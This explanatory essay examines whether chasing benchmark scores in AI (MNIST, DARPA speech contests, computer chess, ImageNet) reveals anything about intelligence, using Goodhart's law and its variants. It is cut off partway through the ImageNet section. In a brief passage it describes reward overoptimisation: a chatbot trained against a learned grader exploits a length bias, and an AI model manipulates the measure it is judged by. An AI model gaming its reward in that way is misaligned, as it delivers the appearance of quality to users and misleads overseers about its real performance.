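# Goodhart's law and AI benchmarks: does chasing scores teach us anything about intelligence?

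## What benchmarks are, what Goodhart's law says, and what would count as a discovery

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that many research groups use to compare their systems. Researchers have made benchmarks out of handwritten digits, photographs, school examinations, puzzles and software bugs, and since the late 1980s much of the field's work has been a competition for higher scores on them. This competition accompanied the rise of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) and of today's language models.

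Benchmarks are subject to Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics that a measure tends to lose its link to what people chose it to measure once it becomes a target. A rising score may therefore mean that AI systems are getting better at the ability the test stands for, or that their builders are getting better at the test. Even when the ability has improved, whether anybody has learned something about intelligence is a separate question.

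### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset in two portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. One of the best-known examples is MNIST, where the problem is to identify handwritten digits in small greyscale images. Model builders get a training set of 60,000 images labelled with the correct digits, which they may use however they like. Another 10,000 images form the test set, which builders keep out of training and use only for scoring.

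The images are split into training and test sets because a program can memorise answers. A program that stored all 60,000 training images with their answers would score 100% on those images, but the stored answers would not help it with the test images, and it might be unable to read a single new digit.

The score is an average over the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

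Here $D_e$ is the test set, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its correct label and $f$ the system. For MNIST, $\ell$ is 0 when the system's answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so 95 mistakes on 10,000 images give an error of 0.95%. LeNet-5, an early neural network, had this error on the leaderboard that Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's makers, kept on his personal web page. The *Datasets* chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* reproduces the February 1999 version. A simple linear classifier had an error of 12.0%. A method that looked up the most similar training images had 5.0%, and the best entry, a combination of several networks, had 0.7%.

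According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, such a number estimates the error the system would make on new images from the same source if three conditions hold: the test images were not used to build the system, they were drawn independently from one source, and there are enough of them. These conditions can fail in mundane ways. MNIST's makers started from government data in which census employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits, so they had to mix the two groups to get a sensible split between training and test data.

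### The speech contests

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how AI researchers from the 1950s to the mid-1980s had many theories of intelligence and no agreed way to choose among them. John McCarthy thought logical reasoning was central to intelligence. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated human problem-solving, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. Each camp had demonstrations on toy problems, but these rarely led to anything larger. The main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, set few conditions until the results disappointed it.

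Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and the field lost most of its funding. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to fund the subject without relying on anyone's promises. Research groups would compete to transcribe a recording that none of their programs had processed before, and DARPA would count the correct words. The winner would get the grant, and all the entrants would have to share their methods. This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework.

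Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow the last and how each sound tends to appear in the signal. BBN won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical model beat the rules decisively. According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, linguists with theories to defend had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

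A crude word count settled a dispute that two decades of argument had failed to resolve. It also changed researchers' daily habits. The *Datasets* chapter quotes Kenneth Church's recollection that people who had at first objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour.

The drawback was that researchers had to score their theories of language and intelligence but no longer had to argue for them. Nobody at BBN had to show that people understand speech in anything like the way a hidden Markov model transcribes it. The count gave no weight to a word's meaning or its importance in the sentence. Koch and Peterson list other qualities that scientists ordinarily value but a single accuracy figure leaves out: explainability, simplicity, consistency with theory, and efficient use of data. Early machine learning papers often contained a "learning curve", which plots accuracy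 against the number of training examples and so rewards methods that learn from few examples. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

They also think the habit narrowed the field. In 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, they find that work on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013 while work on rival methods stagnated. If only a record score counts, the safest career move is to make a small change to the model that holds the record. But they give at least as much weight to graphics processors, huge datasets and funding from large technology firms, so benchmarks are at most one cause among several.

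### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law started as an offhand joke about central banking. Several central banks had set targets for the growth of the money supply, relying on statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy that then broke down. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England at the time. In a recollection reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he concedes that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway. Even so, the breakdowns looked worst for the very measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

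The regularities were real. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that a relationship can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. The same point applies fairly well to benchmarks. It is no accident that systems that read digits well also score well on MNIST, but the link depends on people mostly building systems to read digits.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had the idea slightly before Goodhart. He presented an early version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with the idea first and says Goodhart reached it independently. Campbell's law is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more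 it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. This is broader than Goodhart's remark, which concerned only the number, because it also covers damage to the work being measured. Ravitch (2012), in *What is Campbell's Law?*, uses it to explain cheating, narrowed curricula and teaching to the test in schools.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is snappier and stronger than Goodhart's version, which described only a tendency. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence would make every benchmark worthless as soon as people competed on it, which is not what happened.

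### Four mechanisms

The damage this pressure does depends on its mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional.** Let a system's score be its true ability plus luck, $M = G + \text{noise}$. The luck might lie in which questions the test happens to contain. Whoever picks the system with the highest $M$ is picking partly for ability and partly for luck, so the winner's ability will usually be less impressive than its score. How much less depends on the test's reliability $r$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. If ability and luck both follow a normal distribution and the luck averages out to zero, the expected ability behind a score $m$ is

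$$E[G \mid M = m] = \mu + r\,(m - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score. Suppose the average is 60 and the variance of scores is 100, of which 80 comes from ability and 20 from luck. Then $r$ is 0.8. A system that scores 70, 10 points above average, has an expected ability of 68, about 8 points above average. The other 2 points are luck, and on a fresh test they should on average disappear.

Every imperfect measure has this effect, but it's fairly benign. A higher score still implies a higher expected ability, so the systems stay in the same order and only the gaps between them shrink. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows how reliable the measure is can work out how much to subtract from a high score.

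The good news depends on how the errors are distributed, however. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). With normally distributed errors, they find only a weak Goodhart effect. If very large errors are common enough (technically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower value of the goal. This happens because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme merit. A benchmark would come close to this if luck changed most systems' scores by a point or two but a handful had gained thirty points by seeing the answers in advance.

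In the **extremal** form of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. In 1999, fewer mistakes on MNIST meant a system was better at reading handwritten digits. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, which leaves 13 errors in 10,000 images, and the images that the best systems still get wrong are pathological cases. A system that gets one more of them "right" has matched the label someone gave a scrawl. At this level the score no longer tracks reading ability, though nothing is wrong with the test set or the scoring.

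In the **causal** form, somebody acts on the score, or on something connected with it, and this changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher drills general test-taking skill, scores on both may rise while the correlation between them falls. A cruder example is a teacher who alters the marks, which changes the score without changing what the students have learned.

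*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives an example closer to AI. Suppose a program learns from human judgements to grade a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality in the human data, and the grader learns to reward length. A chatbot trained against this grader then produces longer answers that are no better, because length doesn't itself improve an answer.

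The last mechanism, **adversarial** Goodhart, needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant use the (possibly apocryphal) story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Similarly, a company that knows customers will choose by a leaderboard can tune a special version of its product for the leaderboard, or test many versions privately and publish the best result. Gao and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial" for cases in which the AI model itself manipulates the measure.

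These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A larger test set reduces the influence of luck on scores, and so the regressional effect, but it does nothing about a company that has trained on the answers.

### Contamination, shortcuts and construct validity

AI researchers have their own vocabulary for what goes wrong with scores, most of it more specific than Goodhart's.

*Adaptive overfitting* is the inflation of scores that results when people repeatedly use results on the same test set to choose methods. For example, a hundred versions of a digit reader might each have a true error of 1%. On 10,000 test images, chance moves each measured error by about a tenth of a percentage point in either direction. If the versions' mistakes were independent, the best of the hundred would show an error of around 0.75%, and anyone who published that result would be claiming an improvement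 that did not exist. The organisers of the Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting film ratings that drew 44,014 submissions, guarded against this by using half of their secret ratings for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It violates the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, and it is hard to rule out for language models because they are trained on huge amounts of text copied from the web. *Training on the test task* means preparing a model for the kind of question a benchmark contains, without using the test questions themselves. This preparation is not improper, and it misleads only when one of the models being compared has had it and the other has not.

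A *shortcut* is a pattern in the test data that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose one clerk with a thick pen had written every seven in MNIST. A system could then identify the sevens by stroke width. Splitting the data into training and test sets would not expose the shortcut, because the thick strokes would appear in both.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score near its ceiling and can't be reliably told apart. MNIST was approaching saturation by 1999. Its best entry made 70 mistakes and the next best 80, but chance alone moves such counts by eight or nine. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, judge that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026.

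In recent tests, a model's score also depends on the *harness*, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use during the test. A better harness can raise the score even if the model stays the same.

Several of these problems involve *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where construct validity has long been a problem for intelligence testing. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a property of arguments and write it as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measured scores of a set of models $F$, together with some assumptions $A$, imply a conclusion $I$. Stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions.

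The TIMIT collection, which came out of DARPA's 1986 speech programme, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. About 70% of them were men, 578 were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. If the training and test data are properly split, a good score on TIMIT shows that a program can transcribe more sentences from people like these. It shows that the program can recognise American speech in general only if we assume that other speakers of American English sound similar enough for it to transcribe them too. According to the *Datasets* chapter, early speech recognisers had significant demographic and racial biases.

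### Hardt and the critics

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks the success of benchmarks needs explaining, because they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts all the complaints he lists about them: narrow goals, gaming, artefacts in the data, biased datasets and badly treated annotators. Researchers also broke the rule from statistical theory that test sets should be kept hidden. They put them on the internet and tuned their models against them for years.

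Hardt's explanation depends on the difference between a score and a ranking. A system's accuracy on one dataset does not carry over to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of systems mostly does, as researchers found for ImageNet, a photograph-labelling benchmark they had reused for most of a decade. On this view, a benchmark's main scientific product is the knowledge that one method beats another, which can be sound even if every score is inflated.

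Hardt is less confident about benchmarks for language models. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on, so a worse model may win because it was trained more heavily for the test. Many current benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into a single ranking, which raises the same problems as a voting system. Adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. As models become more capable than the people who mark their answers, researchers turn to other models as judges, and these favour their own output. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports Hardt's current view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

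The critics start with the conclusions people draw from the scores. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2020) took the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything and finds the outside world behind a door marked "Everything Else". They object to benchmarks that stand for vision or language understanding in general, but accept tests of a tightly defined task such as machine translation, so long as the test reflects the job. Any dataset is finite and reflects the point of view of whoever selected it, so a record score on it cannot show general ability.

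The philosopher Raphaël Millière goes further, arguing in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that there are hard limits to what anyone can infer about intelligence from behaviour alone, and that researchers should stop chasing scores and uncover the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. The program that stores all its training images gives this argument some support. On those images, it gives the same answers as a real reader and differs only in how it arrives at them.

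A decent reply is that nobody needs to open the program to catch it, because testing it on new digits is enough. In general, more varied tests rule out more shortcuts, which is what a good benchmark designer tries to do. But tests rule out only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for, and a shortcut that works on all the available data will pass every time. Millière's demand seems right for claims about intelligence, or at least those claims seem to need some evidence besides the score. It is stricter than necessary for the claim that one method beats another at reading digits.

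Hardt and Millière contradict each other less than their slogans suggest, because they draw different conclusions from the scores. Even the modest conclusion has limits. Lotfi and colleagues point to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when support vector machines, a rival statistical method, looked stronger than neural networks on benchmarks and researchers switched to them. The ranking may well have been correct for the data and computers of the time, but it did not show that neural networks would gain far more from larger datasets and faster chips.

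### Three kinds of discovery

Whether the chase for benchmark scores teaches us anything about intelligence depends on what counts as a lesson. The chase could produce at least three kinds of lesson, and each needs different evidence.

One kind of discovery is a *method that transfers*, a technique that somebody found by raising one score and that also works on tasks nobody tuned it for. The evidence is its success on those other tasks. A method can qualify even if its original score was inflated, because it can owe part of that score to luck or overfitting and still be the best method available on the next benchmark.

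A more ambitious result would be an *explanation of intelligence*, a finding about how intelligent behaviour arises in machines, people or animals. A score can't provide this by itself. Researchers also have to look inside the system, compare it with a brain, or derive a prediction from it that could turn out false. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind observes that AI gained its abilities largely through repeated attempts to improve performance, without the theoretical foundations that reliable technology usually rests on, so there is no reason to expect record scores to come with explanations.

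The remaining kind is a *finding about the task*, which shows that a task needs more, fewer or different abilities than people had thought. For example, a machine passes a test that everyone thought required understanding, and closer inspection shows that it didn't. This is knowledge, and sometimes surprising, though it often looks like a disappointment. The inspection is necessary because a machine that understands could also get a high score.

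The DARPA contests are a useful test case. They showed that a program that learns from data could beat hand-written rules. The contests did not invent this method, since hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but the method transferred, and statistical learning went on to beat hand-written rules at many other tasks. The contests also produced a finding about the task that linguists had not expected: a program can transcribe speech better than its rule-based rivals without any explicit theory of language. They taught us nothing about how people understand speech.

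## Chess: a test of thought that was passed by search

Long before DARPA's speech contests, AI researchers had a task with an agreed scoring rule, winning at chess. Chess has no test set to leak or overfit, because the opponent supplies new positions in every game, and a checkmate is beyond dispute. Winning is about as good a measure of chess skill as there can be. But researchers picked chess because they thought it measured something much more general.

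### The fruit fly

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) explains that Shannon chose chess because its rules and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and people generally agree that it takes thinking. He concluded that a machine that played well would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by "thinking".

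Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in 1958, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Hackett, *The biggest mistake in AI research*). But they required the machine to find good moves for the right reasons, by something like human thought, a condition that later researchers mostly dropped.

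When the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time on chess in 1965, he called chess the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists breed this fruit fly because it is simple and convenient, and because what they learn from it applies to other species. Chess was convenient too, partly for reasons unrelated to thought. According to Ensmenger, players already had a notation that suited computers, a huge literature, numerical ratings and a calendar of tournaments, so chess programmers could show measurable progress every year, which few other AI researchers could do.

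### How a program searches

In principle, a computer could play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end. A typical master game lasts about 84 plies (a ply is one move by one player), with about 38 legal moves at each. That makes about 38<sup>84</sup> lines of play, a number with 133 digits, so a real program has to stop after some number of plies and estimate who is ahead.

It makes this estimate with an evaluation function. The simplest version counts material: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, with Black's total subtracted from White's. Better versions add terms for things like the safety of the king, each with its own weight:

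$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position, $\phi_i$ a feature of it and $w_i$ the feature's weight. The program then works backwards from the positions where it stopped, assuming that White will always choose the highest value and Black the lowest. This is the minimax rule:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} v(s) & \text{if the search stops at } s \\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

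where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, and the program checks them from left to right:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −3 | skipped | skipped | −3 or worse |
| C | +5 | 0 | skipped | 0 or worse |

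Black's best reply to A leaves White one pawn up. White loses a bishop after the first reply to B, so B is already worse than A, and the program can skip the other two replies because they can't make B any better. The second reply to C also makes it worse than A, so the program can skip the third. It chooses A after evaluating six positions, the same move it would have chosen after evaluating all nine.

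The saving is much larger in a real game if the program tries strong replies first. With 38 moves for each side, there are 1,444 positions after two plies. In the best case, the program examines all 38 replies to the first move and only one refutation of each of the other 37, for a total of 75 positions.

Stopping a search at a fixed depth causes the horizon effect. A program that stops just after its queen takes a rook may count the rook as a gain, even though the opponent's next move would capture the queen. So chess programs usually add a "quiescence search", which plays out captures and checks until the position settles.

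### What the tournaments selected for

Shannon had described two kinds of program. Type A examines every move to a certain depth, and Type B examines only the promising ones, as he thought a master does. He preferred Type B and expected Type A to be slow and weak.

Tournaments favoured Type A programs. Selective programs sometimes threw away the best move, while minimax programs played better on faster computers even if their authors had no new ideas. According to Ensmenger, researchers almost completely abandoned the alternatives after Chess 4.0, a Type A program, won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s. From 1980, a $100,000 prize for beating the world champion narrowed their attention further. Ensmenger concludes that computers got much better at chess, "but increasingly no one much cared".

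John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, was already complaining about this in a 1989 draft, where he described chess programming as more of a sport and a business than a science. The best-known version is his book review *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 racing their flies: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

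McCarthy noted that human players ignore most moves and reason by analogy. If a move failed in one position, they will not reconsider it in a similar one unless something relevant has changed. Early programs used both methods, but later ones dropped them in favour of computing power. Human players also think about the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately before considering how they interact. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, but the programs of 1997 could not have searched it deeply. As a remedy, McCarthy proposed a tournament with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines.

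This is closer to Campbell's law than to Goodhart's, because the score remained an accurate measure of chess skill but competing for it distorted the research. It is hard to say how much more researchers would have learned otherwise, since selective programs might have stayed weak without teaching anyone much. Tournaments were also not the only obstacle. McCarthy recalls a DARPA manager in the 1970s who accepted that a student's chess program was relevant to pattern recognition in general, but asked that the dissertation not acknowledge DARPA's support.

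### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, combined 30 processors with 480 purpose-built chess chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that it searched an average of 126 million positions per second during the match's longer searches. In three minutes, it could examine all lines to about 12 plies. It searched much deeper along forcing lines, in which one side has few reasonable replies. In tests on a smaller version, some reached an estimated 40 plies.

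The chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the team created and tuned most of them by hand. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, since the file might then open. Campbell and colleagues say this detail was critical in the second game. The team also consulted the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and used an opening book of about 4,000 positions and a database of 700,000 games.

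An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, and a new version beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence of superiority, and the machine played too few games to earn a rating before IBM took it apart. The team had also added features in response to problems it saw in the 1996 games, which is something like tuning on the test set. It had prepared openings for Kasparov too, but none of them came up. Later machines removed any doubt that computers were overtaking the best human players. Kasparov has since written that a chess app on a phone can be stronger than Deep Blue.

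The gains in chess were therefore real, but they were not good evidence of thought. Among people, skill at chess depends on perception, memory and planning, which are useful for many other things. François Chollet later used this observation to argue against treating skill as a measure of intelligence. A programmer can raise a machine's chess score directly, without building any of those general abilities. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

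On this reading, Deep Blue's victory showed that championship chess does not require general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Ensmenger quotes, had believed that chess required thought, but decided that thought could be bypassed, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The result surprised experts. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that he told students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

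Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected that a machine good at chess would reveal something central to human thought, but Deep Blue played very well by a method that no person could use. IBM claimed on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) called this claim inaccurate and the habit of moving the goalposts harmful to the field. Korf has a point about the label, since search was one of AI's oldest techniques, but Deep Blue's method differs from human thought whatever we call it.

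### AlphaZero

Twenty years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a champion without the handwritten chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the game's result, $v$. Its weights are random at the start, so both outputs are initially worthless.

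AlphaZero learns by playing itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The number of times it explored each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which are usually a bit better than the network's first guess because some looking ahead has gone into them. When the game ends, the result $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

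$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. An improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better move probabilities to imitate.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind (2018) later reported a 1,000-game match with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

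AlphaZero did this while searching about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. That is still far more than a person searches. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat. The comparison with Stockfish also understates AlphaZero's total computation, because AlphaZero does far more arithmetic per position and its nine hours of self-play occupied 5,000 specialised chips, or about five years of work for a single chip.

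Silver and colleagues offer an explanation for why this kind of search suits a neural network. An evaluation function is a proxy for winning, and minimax selects its extreme values, so one badly misjudged position can determine the move. This is a small Goodhart problem inside the chess program. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations of many positions that follow a move, so the errors tend to cancel out.

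The result is also relevant to McCarthy's complaint, because AlphaZero restored the selectivity that programmers had given up around 1970, this time by learning which moves to ignore. McCarthy had also written that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary" for the game of Go. AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without being programmed to divide the board, so programming that step was unnecessary, though the network may do something similar internally.

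### The bitter lesson

The second reading of the chess story is that it illustrates a general pattern in AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems. In Sutton's account, this is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls. An opposing approach eventually wins by using much more computation for search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper. Sutton's first example is chess, followed by Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

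Deep Blue is an awkward example of this. In notes on Sutton's essay, Nielsen calls it a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge, and the builders' own accounts support him. Slides about the chip from Hot Chips, a chip design conference, list one aim as including every evaluation term found in chess books. After losing in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. But it also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the 1997 result which change mattered more.

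AlphaZero is much better evidence for Sutton's view. It had the rules, a network shaped to fit the board and a few settings such as the typical number of legal moves, and it beat a program containing decades of human chess knowledge. The same algorithm also learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one of these games cannot play another well.

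Nielsen's more damaging objection is that Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen guesses that a system like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Silver and colleagues' survey of earlier work provides a little evidence for this. NeuroChess, a 1995 program that learned its evaluations with a neural network, won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. Anyone who followed the bitter lesson in the 1990s would have lost tournaments for years before it proved right.

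It is also unclear how far the lesson extends. A computer can play millions of games of chess against itself and score each one correctly, but few real problems allow this. Nielsen mentions factoring large numbers, where human insight into algorithms has brought more progress than faster hardware. He also quotes physics researchers who say some of their problems are nearly hopeless unless the network has the relevant symmetries built in. Even for chess, Silver and colleagues thought some conventional techniques would probably make AlphaZero stronger.

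The bitter lesson seems a good rule of thumb about where to invest over the long run, and chess is one of the better cases for it. But Sutton offers it as a lesson about how to build AI systems, not as an account of how minds work. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

### Looking inside the winner

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the network had learned concepts that human players use, although it had never seen a human game. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was one of the researchers.

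They turned human ideas into functions that assign a number to any position. Some came from Stockfish's evaluation function, such as king safety and mobility, and they wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They took positions from 100,000 human games, showed them to AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity in each of its 20 layers. Then they fitted a probe, a simple linear formula that tries to recover the concept's value from that activity. For graded concepts they measured its success on 30,000 new positions by

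$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the true value in position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always guesses the average gets 0. For comparison they fitted probes to the raw board, to see what the network's own processing had added, and to random numbers.

For Stockfish's overall score for a position, $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on, once training had passed 64,000 of its million steps. The probes began to detect many concepts at around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Early in training, the network's estimate of who would win depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run gave very similar results. The probes could also detect whether the opponent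 was threatening checkmate, so the network was computing at least one move ahead before any search began. They failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns.

McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe finds only a correlation, so the network may be tracking something that merely accompanies the human concept. Stockfish's formulas are also only one version of what human players mean by king safety. Still, people and AlphaZero learned chess in very different ways and ended up with overlapping ideas, which suggests that those ideas come from the game more than from human habit. This modest explanation of how one kind of intelligent behaviour arises could not have come from tournament results.

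*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Schut and colleagues, instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. A mathematical comparison found features in AlphaZero's games that human games did not contain. The researchers then extracted new concepts from the network without naming them beforehand, and used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions that illustrated them. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions to test whether people can understand and apply the concepts. Four players are too few to show how widely such knowledge could spread, and players this strong are not typical students. The work also highlighted that AlphaZero is trained to evaluate positions accurately on the assumption that both sides play perfectly, whereas a person is trying to beat a fallible opponent.

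Neither study was meant to make AlphaZero stronger. Probing came from research on interpreting neural networks, much of it on image and language models, and the chess expertise came from people like Kramnik. The pursuit of the score produced a system worth examining. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it played at a superhuman level and had learned without human examples. A high score alone would not have been enough. Deep Blue also beat the best human player, but anyone who examined it would have found mostly the 8,000 features its builders had put there.

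## ImageNet: why a test set used for a decade still ranked models correctly

For about a decade, the builders of image classifiers scored their models on the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom, and used the scores to decide what to try next. When researchers finally tested the models on new photographs, every model scored worse, but their ranking stayed almost the same. By the textbook rules, reusing the photographs this way should have ruined the test.

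### The dataset and the contest

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet in 2009. They took nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and entered them into image search engines. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to confirm what each photograph showed. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were right.

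An annual contest that ran until 2017 used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, including well over a hundred kinds of dog, with roughly a thousand training photographs for each category. The contest kept its test labels secret, but most researchers developed and compared their models on another 50,000 photographs whose labels were public, so in practice these were the test set. The contest's main score, top-5 accuracy, counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy allows only one guess.

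In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with a neural network now known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used image features designed by hand. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

AlexNet was a deep convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere in the image. LeNet-5 had already used this method to read digits in the 1990s, but AlexNet was much larger, and its makers trained it on graphics processors with far more data. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, describe this combination as the key finding of ImageNet's early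 years, and it also brought large improvements in other computer vision tasks.

The contest also rewarded residual connections, which appeared in a 2015 network called ResNet. In a very deep network, the signal that tells each layer how to change tends to fade as it travels back from the output, so the early layers hardly learn. A residual block computes

$$y = x + F(x)$$

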